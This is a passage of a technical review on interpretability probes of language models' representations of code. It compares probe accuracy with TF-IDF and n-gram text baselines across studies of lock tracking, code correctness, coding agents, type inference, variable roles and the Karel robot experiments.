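Standard text-processing settings can badly weaken the baseline on code. By default, the Python library scikit-learn treats only runs of two or more letters, digits or underscores as words. It reduces `total += x` and `count += 2` to `total` and `count`, losing the digit that distinguishes the stepper from the gatherer. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, removed common English words from their prompts. This makes sense for problems stated in English but would delete `for`, `if` and `not` from a program.

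TF-IDF weighting keeps brackets and common keywords from outweighing rarer, more informative tokens:

weight(g, d) = tf(g, d) × idf(g)

idf(g) = 1 + ln[(1 + N) / (1 + df(g))]

Here tf(g, d) is the number of times n-gram g occurs in program d, N is the number of training programs, and df(g) is the number of training programs that contain g. If `for` occurs in 899 of 999 training programs and `mean` in 19, their idf values are 1.11 and 4.91, so a single `mean` has more weight than three uses of `for` (4.91 against 3.32). The vocabulary and the idf values must come from the training programs only.

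Most TF-IDF implementations scale each program's vector to length 1. This removes much of the information about how long the program is, so length needs its own baseline. In one of Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, the number of words in the prompt had an average AUROC of 0.73 for predicting whether Qwen2.5-1.5B would succeed, compared with 0.63 for TF-IDF and 0.68 for the probe.

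The last step is to train a logistic regression on the weights. There are usually more n-grams than programs, so the classifier can fit its training labels perfectly, and the result depends heavily on the penalty on large coefficients. For both the text classifier and the probe, Lugoloobi and colleagues used validation data to choose this penalty from the same eight values. They also selected the probe's layer and token position, so the probe still had more options.

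As with any probe, copies of a program have to stay together on one side of the split, as do files from one project and solutions to one problem. To find near-copies, one can divide the number of distinct n-grams two programs share by the number that occur in either. Two programs with 90 distinct n-grams each, 80 of them shared, have an overlap of 80/100, or 0.8. Risse and colleagues cite a study that found duplicates in vulnerability data sets, some with contradictory labels.

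### What n-grams capture and what they miss

Character n-grams record parts of names. They also record indentation, spacing and the digits inside numbers, which may reveal an author or a project. Token n-grams cover more code with the same n. For example, `for x in range` is four tokens long but 14 characters long.

Both kinds can use distant cues. A three-token window could not distinguish the earlier pair of loops that end in `a += step`, but a whole-program model can, because only one contains `for step`. This cue disappears if the names vary from program to program.

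A linear n-gram model can't combine cues when the effect of one depends on another. Suppose that a program sets `flag` to `True` or `False` and that, after some unrelated code, it may contain the line `flag = not flag`. Let t, f and n be the total weights of the n-grams for the two opening values and for the extra line:

| Opening value | Extra line | Final value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | True | t |
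| False | Yes | True | f + n |
| True | Yes | False | t + n |
| False | No | False | f |

The scores of the two programs that end in `True` add up to t + f + n, and so do the scores of the two that end in `False`. The classifier therefore can't rank both of the first pair above both of the second, whatever its weights are, even if the vectors are scaled to length 1.

In longer chains of updates, order also matters. If `x` starts at 1, running `x += 3` and then `x *= 2` gives 8, while the reverse order gives 5. When other lines separate the two updates, the programs for the two orders have almost the same short n-grams.

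Labels that come from running code are a good test of a probe, but not necessarily a hard one. Chen and colleagues used probes to predict the single-digit results of short programs, averaging 80 percent accuracy at the best layer. Average accuracy in the first 15 percent of layers already ranged from 20 to 72 percent depending on the model and task, so some answers can be decoded very early. A text classifier would show how much of this early accuracy comes from constants in the code and the uneven distribution of answers.

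### Keeping track of locks

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, compared probes with text classifiers on a task that requires keeping track of changing file locks. An agent has to move files without touching locked ones. It sees which files are locked at the start, but after every second command a background job flips the lock of a random file and announces which file it was, but not whether the file is now locked. Replaying the history shows which files are currently locked.

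The probes read Qwen3-8B's hidden state at the last token before each reply, and a TF-IDF classifier received the same text as the model. A simple rule repeated the last lock value written for the file. On 1,155 decisions from held-out episodes, balanced accuracy was as follows:

| File | Probe (%) | TF-IDF (%) | Last written value (%) | Replay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha.log | 79.2 | 75.4 | 77.4 | 100 |
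| beta.log | 80.0 | 79.2 | 78.8 | 100 |
| gamma.log | 76.2 | 75.1 | 77.6 | 100 |
| report.txt | 81.1 | 80.3 | 70.3 | 100 |
| Mean | 79.1 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 100 |

The probe's average lead over TF-IDF was 1.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.4 to 3.7. TF-IDF did better than the probe on the location of the files, which the agent can see by listing a directory.

The probes' accuracy was 0.92 to 0.96 just after a lock value appeared in the text and 0.55 to 0.70 five turns later. Copying the last written value would produce a similar decline. Five turns contain two or three flips, and if each changes the lock on one of the four files at random, the last written value is still correct 62.5 percent of the time after two flips and 56 percent after three.

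Mouseli and Moayedi also built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one file starts out locked. In both prompts, the background job then flips that file's lock once. The rest of the text is identical, so a linear classifier that associates the word "locked" with locked files must score the wrong prompt higher. TF-IDF ranked none of these pairs correctly, but it ranked all of the comparable pairs without a flip correctly.

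The probes ranked 11 to 65 percent of the flipped pairs correctly, depending on the model and layer, so they were not just copying the opening value. But 9 of the 13 results were below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the highest was measured on only 65 pairs, so the evidence that the probes recovered the updated lock at all is weak.

### Predicting whether code will be correct

Probes can also predict whether a model will solve a programming problem before it writes any code. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on 444 LiveCodeBench programming tasks. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted with an AUROC of 0.881 whether the first attempt would pass the tests. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, and more flexible classifiers given only prompt length did no better.

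To remove the influence of length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each of the hidden state's 2,560 entries and subtracted the prediction:

h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ × length)

The correction lowered the AUROC only to 0.842, so the probe does not depend mainly on linearly encoded prompt length. But the correction leaves information about the problem's topic and vocabulary in the hidden state. A word such as "tree" or a limit such as 10⁹ might indicate a hard problem, and Di Cicco did not test a classifier that could use these cues.

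Lugoloobi and colleagues did run one on LiveCodeBench, with other models. They predicted whether at least one of five attempts would succeed:

| Model | Probe | TF-IDF on the prompt | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Two of the three probes beat TF-IDF by about 0.05 and the third is slightly behind it, though all three look impressive against the length baseline. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved only 14 percent of the problems, which would be about 48 of the 341 in the test set. With so few successes, an AUROC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the small leads are uncertain. Text features accounted for less of the probe's performance in mathematics, where the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 0.84 and TF-IDF averaged 0.64.

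If a text classifier also scored 0.83 on Di Cicco's tasks, the original probe's lead would shrink from 0.22 to 0.05. The probe would then close 30 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, down from 65 percent. The text classifier's actual score could be quite different, because Qwen3-4B solves a different set of problems.

The problem still influences a probe's score when the probe is applied after the model has written the program. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, kept all programs for one problem on the same side of the split. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the AUROC was 0.86 at the first token of the response and 0.90 at the last token of the code. Much of the score therefore seems to reflect the difficulty of the problem rather than errors in the finished program. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions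 to the same problem would separate the two.

### Coding agents and the programs they will write

Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, probed two models while they edited real software projects over dozens of steps. The probes predicted whether the current program parses, passes its tests, fails fewer tests than at the start, or breaks a test that used to pass. The AUROC reached 0.83 for predicting whether the program passes all its tests. Probes that predicted the program's state after later edits stayed above chance up to about 25 steps ahead, a range Silva and colleagues call the agent's latent programming horizon.

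The study kept all runs of a task on one side of the split and tested the probes on a second benchmark. Probes retrained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of about 0.50. The study did not include a lexical baseline. An agent's history can include test reports and error messages, so words such as "passed" or "SyntaxError" might predict several of the labels.

The labeling may create another shortcut. Each token has the label of the most recent edit, and earlier tokens have the label of the original program. Before the first edit, the agent has neither fixed nor broken any tests, so two of the four labels are always "no". The label for passing all the tests should also be "no", since the task is to repair the program. A classifier could score well just by detecting whether the agent has started editing.

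Suppose that 40 of 100 tokens come before the first edit and that half of the other 60 are positive. There are then 30 positives and 70 negatives. A classifier that only detects editing ranks every positive above the 40 early negatives and ties with the other 30:

AUROC = 40/70 + ½ × 30/70 = 0.79

The real proportions may differ, but Silva and colleagues' best scores for passing all the tests (0.73 to 0.83) are in the same range. A text classifier could detect editing from the commands in the history.

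Carrying labels forward also makes the horizon harder to interpret. The median run has 52 steps and two edits, so the label 25 steps ahead can easily be the same as the current one. Giving a baseline the current label and the step number would show how much of the horizon reflects anticipation.

The probes trained to predict whether a program parses may have recognised its programming language instead. On SWE-Bench Pro, which contains several languages, the two models' probes scored 0.76 and 0.73 at layer 1, close to their best scores of 0.78 and 0.74. On SWE-Bench Verified, where the code is in Python and almost always parses, neither exceeded 0.59. Probes trained on one benchmark also scored near chance on the other. Scoring the probes within each language would settle the question.

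The probes for passing all the tests did transfer across projects, with AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.78 at the best layer. Vocabulary specific to one project is therefore unlikely to explain their performance, but "passed" means the same in every project.

### Types in Java and Python

Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, did more to remove lexical cues. They generated 90,000 programs with random names and constants in each of three versions: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without them. Each program calls one of two functions, with the end of the function's name hidden, and only the types determine which function fits. Probes predicted the function, the argument type and the result type, with eight possible types for each of the last two.

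Gorgone and Carcassi compared the probes with controls trained on random labels and did not report a text classifier. The controls stayed near chance, so the selectivity scores are roughly accuracy minus chance. Randomizing names leaves written types visible, and in Java the result type appears right before the call, as in `int y = f_`. For Python with annotations, the probes identified the result type about 96 percent of the time in CodeLlama-7B and 92 percent in SantaCoder. Without annotations, accuracy was about 57 and 53 percent, respectively.

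Even these lower scores are far above the nominal chance of 12.5 percent, but a probe might reach them without working out which function the program calls. If the two functions' result types are independent and evenly distributed, they are the same in one program out of eight. A probe that recognises both types and guesses between the functions would then be right in

1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2 = 56 percent

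of cases. This fits the probes' weak performance at identifying the function itself, about 62 and 54 percent where guessing gives 50. A text classifier could get part of the way by learning, for instance, that `return len(xs)` returns an integer.

The probes identified the argument's type about 97 percent of the time in untyped Python, where a constant such as `30328` or `"a"` often reveals it. When Gorgone and Carcassi gave variables names that contradicted their types, selectivity fell from 84 to 61 points in CodeLlama and from 85 to 76 in SantaCoder. The probes thus relied partly on names, but much of the selectivity remained. An n-gram model trained and tested on the same programs would show how much of the remaining selectivity comes from the constants.

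A probe that transfers between Java and Python may still rely on lexical cues, because quotation marks and decimal points look the same in both languages. Lists are a better test, since a list is written `["a", "b"]` in Python and `Arrays.asList("a", "b")` in Java.

### How to read a tie

A strong n-gram model may itself capture some semantics, because programmers choose names and idioms that fit what a program does. A probe with the same score might be detecting that behaviour more directly. When the two tie, the probe's score is therefore no evidence on these data that the probed model represents semantics, though the model may still do so.

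A tie with the text baseline is more informative when there is more headroom above it. In the lock study, the ceiling is 100 percent, from replay, and the text floor is 77.5 percent, from TF-IDF, which leaves 22.5 points. The probe recovers 7 percent of that gap, or 16 percent at the upper end of the interval for its lead. A linear TF-IDF classifier also can't apply a flip to an opening value, so its score probably doesn't reflect an ability to track the locks. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that these probes extract little about the updated locks.

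A tie also applies only to the position and type of probe that the researchers tested. When Mouseli and Moayedi added a question about a file's lock to the end of the prompt, a linear probe there reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 in later layers. The prompt by then included the agent's latest reply, so a fair text baseline would need both that reply and the question. But changing the hidden state along this probe's direction had almost no effect on the model's answer, shifting it by at most 2 percent of the difference between a locked and an unlocked file.

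A probe and a text classifier can have the same average score but make different errors, as they did on the flipped locks. Researchers can check for this by giving one classifier both the text features and the model's activations, as in conditional probing, or by examining the items that the text classifier gets wrong. However, some of those items may be mislabelled, and a different text classifier might get different items wrong. Researchers can avoid both problems by constructing programs that behave differently but have nearly the same n-grams.

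## Controlled experiments that change the program or its meaning

Replacing `total += x` with `total = x` turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder, Sajaniemi's term for a variable that keeps only the latest value. The rest of the program stays the same. A linear n-gram model's scores for the two versions differ by

s(original) − s(edited) = Σ_g w_g × [v_g(original) − v_g(edited)]

where w_g is the weight of n-gram g and v_g its TF-IDF value in each version. N-grams that the edit doesn't touch cancel out, apart from small effects of scaling the vectors to length 1. The program's topic, style and remaining vocabulary therefore can't help the baseline tell which version contains the gatherer. A classifier that uses only the variable's name gives both versions the same score.

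Researchers can also leave the text of the programs unchanged and change what the instructions mean. They run the programs under the new meanings to get new labels, then train a new probe on the original hidden states. If the states record only the text, the new probe should do about as well as the original one, provided the new meanings are no harder to learn. A lower score suggests that the states are better suited to the original meanings.

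### Matched pairs of variables

Vasson and colleagues tested probes for variable roles on real code. They assigned roles automatically, with rules based on code structure, and paired each variable that had a given role with one that lacked it. Both variables in a pair have the same programming language and kind of declaration and, where possible, similar names and similar numbers of surrounding loops, branches, assignments and calls. This matching makes the language and the general shape of the code much less useful as shortcuts. The test set contains 4,238 pairs, covering eleven roles and four languages.

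The linear probes used hidden states from four layers in each of five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. Each hidden state was taken at an extra mention of the variable, such as `print(total)`, inserted after the relevant statement. One lexical baseline used character n-grams of the variable's name, and another used those of all the code up to the inserted mention.

The main measure was average precision. Sort the variables by score and move a cut-off down the list. Precision P is the share of variables above the cut-off that have the role, and recall R is the share of all variables with the role that are above it. Then

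average precision = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where n numbers the successive cut-offs. A constant score gives the proportion of positives, which is 0.50 in matched pairs. The probes averaged 0.90 and beat both baselines for every role in every model.

The size of the probes' lead depends on the role. For the most-wanted holder, a variable that keeps the best value found so far, the probes reached 0.95 and the code baseline 0.90. The probes therefore close 90 percent of the gap between the constant score and a perfect score, but only half of the gap between the code baseline and a perfect score. The baseline does well because programs usually find a minimum with a line such as `if x < min:` followed by `min = x`. The labelling rules are also based on this kind of structure, so the label is closely tied to how the code is written.

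Label errors also limit what the scores can show. A human annotator checked 660 variables, chosen to include many rare roles and misleading names. In this sample, 85.5 percent of the roles that the rules assigned were correct, but the rules found only 67.8 percent of the roles that the annotator identified, and fewer than half for most-recent holders. Some variables labeled as negatives in the matched pairs therefore probably have the role, so even a probe that detected the true role perfectly would score below 1.

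### Edits that remove a role

Even matched variables come from different programs, which can differ in ways the matching missed. Vasson and colleagues therefore also edited programs to remove the role. In their numerical integration routine, for example, changing `x += step` to `x += step + abs(dy)` turns the stepper `x` into a gatherer. Language models reviewed the edits, and the researchers kept 1,698 pairs in which the original had the role and the edited version did not.

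The researchers didn't retrain the classifiers on the edited programs. Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the original scores higher, with ties counting half:

| Classifier | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|
| Variable name | 0.500 |
| Code up to the inserted mention | 0.750 |
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.813–0.877 |

The range covers the five models. The name classifier necessarily ties on every pair. The code baseline does much better than guessing because the edits leave traces, such as a missing `+=` or a new function call, and the classifier has already learned from other programs which n-grams go with which role. The probes make a quarter to a half fewer errors than this baseline, which is good evidence that they respond to more than short character sequences, though a baseline built on longer sequences or whole tokens might close some of the gap.

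The probes were much worse at detecting when an edit had removed the role. At the cut-offs chosen on matched validation pairs, they still assigned the role to 68 to 71 percent of the edited variables. Their balanced accuracy was 0.610 to 0.637, which implies they correctly assigned the role to more than 90 percent of the original variables.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a probe gives a variable 3 points in all for a loop, a starting value of zero and the name `total`, and 1 more point for an update that accumulates values. The original scores 4 and the edited version, which lacks that update, scores 3. The probe ranks the two correctly, but with a cut-off of 2 it classifies both as gatherers. Most of the score comes from features that usually accompany the role, and the edit does not change them.

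A higher cut-off would reject more of the edited programs, but it would also reject originals with fewer of the usual cues. If the circumstances contribute anywhere from 1 to 5 points, an original can score 2 while an edited version of another program scores 5, so any cut-off that accepts the original also accepts the edited program. Comparing each program only with its own edited version removes this variation. Paired accuracy therefore shows that a probe is sensitive to the behaviour, and the false positives show how much its score also depends on other features.

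The problem is clearer in individual features of the models. Vasson and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. One feature in Gemma 3 4B separated one-way flags, which change at most once between two values, from matched variables with an AUROC of 0.949. On the edited programs, its AUROC fell to 0.354, worse than guessing. The feature's published description is "boolean data types". An edit that lets a flag change back may well add another `True` or `False`, which would strengthen such a feature even though the variable is no longer a one-way flag.

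Approximating the hidden state also makes the probes less sensitive to edits. Probes on the autoencoders' full reconstructions had AUROCs of 0.857 to 0.881 on matched pairs, slightly below the 0.906 to 0.913 of the original probes. But their paired accuracy on edits was only 0.739 to 0.784, about the same as the code baseline.

### Readout position and renaming

Probes at the variable's original occurrence come too early in the line to detect most edits. Probing at the inserted mention solves this but requires changing the program. As a check, Vasson and colleagues trained probes at the end of the unmodified statement. These probes had a paired accuracy of 0.790 to 0.915, compared with 0.856 to 0.920 at the inserted mention in the same layer. Most of the sensitivity therefore does not depend on the inserted text.

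Renaming tests the opposite kind of change, in which the text is different but the role stays the same. Vasson and colleagues took 100 pairs per role and replaced the names of both variables with neutral ones:

| Classifier | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Variable name | 0.602 | 0.492 |
| Code up to the inserted mention | 0.740 | 0.723 |
| Probe on the hidden state | – | 0.878–0.887 |

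Renaming the variable lowered the probes' AUROC by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, so the probes depended little on its name. Their decisions were less stable than their ranking. About 11 percent of the positives and 12 percent of the negatives were classified differently after renaming, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.830 to 0.809. Comments and the names of other variables remained, and these can be just as revealing. For example, a variable next to `best_score` probably holds the best item, whatever its own name.

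The average across languages also hides large differences. For steppers, the probes' AUROC was 0.972 in Python and 0.682 in JavaScript. Each pair is within one language, so recognising the language can't explain the high score in Python. Python's `for i in range(...)` may be an unusually clear sign of a stepper.

To test whether the models use the roles, Vasson and colleagues removed role-related features from three Gemma models while the models solved small programming tasks. The role often disappeared from the solution (in 131 of 187 cases for the largest model), but only 15 of those 187 solutions lacked the role and still passed the tests. For all three models, this success rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate after removing random features. Much of the effect may therefore come from damaging the models' ability to write working code.

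### Meaning-preserving rewrites without a probe

A study can avoid the question of what the probe has learned by using the language model's own predictions. In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) hid the comparison operator in the condition of an `if` statement and had models predict it. They then swapped the two branches, which changed the correct operator, for instance from `==` to `!=`. With the operator hidden, the two versions contain the same tokens in a different order, so a classifier that ignores order must give the same answer to both and cannot get both right.

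The results for 1,425 Java examples were as follows:

| Model | Original (%) | Branches exchanged (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on ordinary language | 48.1 | 29.0 | 1.9 |
| CodeBERT | 84.6 | 63.7 | 59.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 88.0 | 68.3 | 65.2 |

The models trained on code clearly use order and don't merely recall conditions from training. When neither version of the condition appeared in the training data, GraphCodeBERT still got both right 53 percent of the time. Giving the local variables uninformative names lowered its overall score by less than a point.

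Local patterns could explain part of this result. Code often creates an object after checking `x == null` and uses one after checking `x != null`, so a model could choose the operator from the first few words of the branch without working out what the function does. GraphCodeBERT got both versions right in 31 percent of cases when given only ten tokens on each side of the gap, and in 58 percent when given fifty. Ahmed and colleagues compared the models with guessing by operator frequency, which never exceeded 38 percent accuracy on a single version. A classifier trained on the surrounding tokens would be a stricter baseline.

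They also compared the models' vectors for whole functions. Exchanging the branches without correcting the operator changes the function's meaning, but leaves its text closer to the original than correcting the operator as well. In both code models, the version with the wrong operator was farther from the original than the equivalent version was, which is the opposite of what textual similarity would predict. In CodeBERT, the average distances were 2.51 × 10⁻⁵ for the wrong operator and 1.80 × 10⁻⁵ for the equivalent version. But the version with the wrong operator is also less natural code, and the vectors may partly reflect that.

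### The Karel experiment

In real code, it is hard to change the meaning of an instruction without also making the labels easier or harder to predict. An artificial setting gives researchers more control. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) used a simplified version of Karel, a language for steering a robot on a grid. Its five instructions move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and make it put down or pick up a marker. This version has no loops or conditions, so each instruction produces exactly one new state.

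They trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and their final grids. The model never received the states in between. By the end of training, it could write a correct program for 92.4 percent of new sets of grids.

The sequence of states that a program passes through is its trace. Jin and Rinard recorded the trace and the hidden states as the model wrote each program, averaging the hidden states over all layers. Probes then predicted three properties of the robot's state: its direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The combined score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

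score = (direction × position × obstacle)^(1/3)

The linear probe scored 63.2 percent for the current state, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3 percent. The current state includes the effect of the instruction the model is about to write, so even this task requires some prediction.

Jin and Rinard then considered what they call the syntactic record hypothesis, which is that the hidden states contain only the grids and the instructions, and the probe learns to carry out the program. This is a serious possibility because the probe's training includes the correct intermediate states. A control task wouldn't test the hypothesis, because the task's random labels can't be worked out from the instructions.

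### Reassigning the instructions

The alternative labels have to follow rules that a probe could learn in the same way. Jin and Rinard therefore ran the same programs with the instructions' meanings reassigned:

| Instruction | Flipped meaning | Adversarial meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | Move | Turn left |
| `turnRight` | Turn left | Move |
| `turnLeft` | Turn right | Turn right |
| `putMarker` | Put marker | Turn left |
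| `pickMarker` | Pick marker | Turn right |

Suppose a robot facing north on an open grid runs the program `move`, `turnRight`, `move`. Under the original meaning, the robot ends one square north and one square east of its start, facing east. Under the flipped meaning, it ends one square north and one square west, facing west. Under the adversarial meaning, it turns west, moves one square and turns south. The program text and the hidden states are identical in all three cases, and only the labels and the newly trained probes differ.

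The scores for the current state at the end of training were as follows:

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe does best with the original meaning. Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states represent the original semantics, since a record of the text alone should support all three meanings equally well. The adversarial scores are also lower than the flipped ones, which fits their explanation. If the states encode the robot's true position, a probe can obtain the flipped position by mirroring it, but there is no similarly simple way to obtain the adversarial position.

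However, the probe with two hidden layers keeps most of its score, losing only 1.7 points under the flipped meaning and 6.2 under the adversarial one. It can evidently learn rules that the language model never encountered, so its 82.3 percent can't measure what the model itself has computed. Even in a real trace, the direction depends only on the starting direction and on how many more right turns than left turns the program contains, so a flexible classifier could compute it from the instruction counts without knowing their order.

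### Whether the three meanings are equally difficult

The comparison is fair only if the three meanings would be equally hard for a probe to predict without information from the model. Jin and Rinard's appendices don't report the label proportions under each meaning or the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. The rules suggest an important difference, since two of the five instructions turn the robot under the original meaning and four do under the adversarial one.

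If all five instructions are equally common, one can calculate how often the best guess of the robot's direction is right when the guesser knows only the starting direction:

| Instructions executed | Original (%) | Flipped (%) | Adversarial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 44 | 44 | 36 |
| 3 | 36 | 36 | 30 |

The programs in the experiment came from the model and were not a random sample, so the actual percentages will differ. But the adversarial meaning clearly has a lower floor for direction, which would lower the probe's score even if the hidden states contained only text.

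The timing of the drop also fits this explanation. For states two instructions in the past, the probe with two hidden layers scored 85.4 under the original meaning and 83.1 under the adversarial one. For states two instructions in the future, it scored 77.3 and 65.6. Once the instructions are fixed, the probe can apply the new rules almost as well. The gap is large where the next instructions are uncertain, and under the adversarial meaning nearly every instruction changes the robot's direction. The same pattern would arise if the model predicted future states under the original rules, so the timing alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

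The flipped meaning is a better control, because mirroring the rules does not change the frequencies of turning and standing still. But the model's input contains the final grids, which show the program's result under the original meaning. This text directly helps a probe predict the original labels, but it helps with the flipped labels only after mirroring.

Jin and Rinard ran an additional experiment that addresses this. They replaced the final grids with empty ones and fed the model the random reference programs instead of letting it write its own. For the state one instruction in the past, the drops in the score were as follows:

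| Probe | Flipped, with final grids | Flipped, without | Adversarial, with final grids | Adversarial, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4.5 | 0.7 | 9.7 | 9.1 |
| One hidden layer | 1.9 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 15.1 |
| Two hidden layers | 1.7 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

Without the final grids, the difference between the original and flipped meanings almost disappears. Jin and Rinard note that the small difference remaining for the linear probe grew steadily as the model improved, and that empty grids were unlike anything in the training data. Still, the control with balanced difficulty gives very weak evidence here, and the control with a large drop has labels that are harder to predict.

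### Predicting future states

Jin and Rinard also asked whether the hidden states contain information about instructions that the model has not yet written. They compared the probes with a baseline that takes the true current state and assumes that nothing will change:

| Method | Current state | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| Probe with one hidden layer | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
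| Probe with two hidden layers | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Repeating the true current state | 100.0 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Every probe does worse than the baseline at predicting one step ahead. At two steps, only the probe with two hidden layers does better, by 1.7 points. The baseline's high scores also show that the robot's state changes slowly, so a raw accuracy of 79 percent is much less impressive.

The baseline has an unfair advantage because it starts from the true state, which the probe has to infer. A method that identified the current state correctly 82.3 percent of the time and then repeated it as its prediction would score roughly 0.823 × 75.6, or 62 percent, two steps ahead. The probe's 77.3 percent is well above that, so the hidden states very probably contain some information about what comes next.

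That information need not come from simulating the program. The final grids show where the robot will end up, and a classifier could use them to guess the last few states. A text baseline that receives the grids and the instructions written so far would measure how accurate these guesses are, but Jin and Rinard's comparison doesn't include one.

### High scores early in training

The probes also scored high at times during the first half of training, when the model wrote a correct program only about 10 percent of the time. This happened because the model wrote nearly the same program for every task. About a fifth of the way through training, it always produced nine `pickMarker` instructions. The robot never moves or turns in that program, so a probe could correctly predict its position relative to the start (always zero) and its direction (always the starting direction) without tracing anything.

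The flipped meaning shows this problem because it leaves `pickMarker` unchanged, so the original and flipped labels are identical and the difference between the scores is zero. Under the adversarial meaning, the same program becomes nine right turns. During this period, the difference between the original and adversarial scores fluctuated widely and was often negative. Jin and Rinard attribute this to some sets of programs being easier under one meaning than under the other.

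Probe scores fell as the programs became more varied, then rose again when the model began to write correct programs. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's score and the share of correct programs were closely correlated (R² = 0.90). But this correlation comes from about ten snapshots of a single training run, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be correlated. The growing difference between the original and flipped scores is more informative because it removes whatever the probe can learn equally well under both meanings.

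### A corrected version of the experiment

In a follow-up study, *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) criticise their own design on similar grounds. They write that the adversarial drop could reflect a harder task, because instructions that had no effect on position or direction now turn the robot. They also identify the model's own programs and the visible final grids as a confounder, since both carry information about the original rules.

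The follow-up starts from a more precise question. Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the language model's training data follow rules A and the probe's labels follow rules B. If M is the original set of rules and M′ an alternative, the contribution of the model's training is

effect = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

Measuring this directly would require training another language model on M′. But if acc(M′, M) is no higher than acc(M, M′), then

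effect ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

and the right-hand side requires only a new probe. Jin and Rinard also require the alternative rules to be no harder than the original ones when the model and the probe both use them.

To meet these conditions, they exchanged the meanings of only `move`, `turnLeft` and `turnRight`, and left the marker instructions alone. They used random test programs and replaced the final grid with a copy of the starting grid. Since all instructions are equally likely, the label proportions are the same under both sets of rules. A classifier that used only the text would also do equally well under both, because the new rules only rename three instructions. Any systematic drop must therefore come from what the language model learned.

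The approximate results at the end of training were as follows:

| States probed | Probe | Score (%) | Drop under the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 instructions | One hidden layer | 48 | 12 |
| After 6–10 instructions | Two hidden layers | 51 | 15 |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 instructions | One hidden layer | 52 | 4 |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 instructions | Two hidden layers | 58 | 7 |

The drops were positive for all the probes, including the linear one. This is much stronger evidence than the original experiment gave that the model's hidden states favour the true meaning of the instructions. The effect is smaller for program lengths whose results never appeared in the training data, although the raw scores there are higher. Comparing raw scores would have suggested that the model handles the unfamiliar lengths better.

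The size of the drop depends on the alternative meaning. Exchanging only `move` and `turnLeft` gave nearly the same results, but exchanging only `turnLeft` and `turnRight` gave a drop of about zero. Jin and Rinard explain that mirrored paths produce very similar labels, and they argue that one valid alternative with a positive result is enough. This is reasonable for showing that the model contributes something, but the drop does not measure how much of the probe's score comes from the model, because a different choice of rules would give a different number.

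The method is difficult to apply outside such a setting because it needs an alternative meaning as natural as the original. Jin and Rinard point out that this is a problem for properties such as part of speech, since it is unclear what a world in which "dog" is an adverb would look like. Python has no obvious set of interchangeable instructions either.

A different control also worked on artificial tasks but failed on real code. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether the values their probes decoded could repair a model's errors, using wrong values as the control. Wrong values did harm in all 18 runs on synthetic tasks, but on executed Python they repaired errors in every model. The decoded value still did better in the clearest case, by 0.49 to 0.33, but the control could no longer separate what the model had computed from what the prompt already contained.

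## Published probes re-examined against text-only classifiers

A text classifier is much easier to add to a published probing study than edited programs or alternative meanings, because it needs only the original inputs, labels and data splits, and not the language model. Garg used text classifiers to re-examine four influential probing claims, about the locations of places, the board in a game of Othello, the truth of statements and the personal characteristics of users. None of these claims concerns code, but the alternative explanations are the same as for code.

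For each claim, Garg trained linear classifiers, decision-tree ensembles and small neural networks on surface features of the inputs, using the probe's training data. The floor is the score of the classifier that did best on validation data. The shares of headroom reported below assume a ceiling of 1, which is exact only for Othello.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2's hidden state at the last token of a name. The probes predicted the coordinates of places and the dates of people, creative works and news headlines, and Gurnee and Tegmark took the high scores as evidence that the model represents space and time. Garg's classifiers received only counts of the character sequences in the same names, two to four characters long. The scores are values of R²:

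| Data | Text floor | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Share of headroom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70 and 77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63 and 75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17 and 4 |
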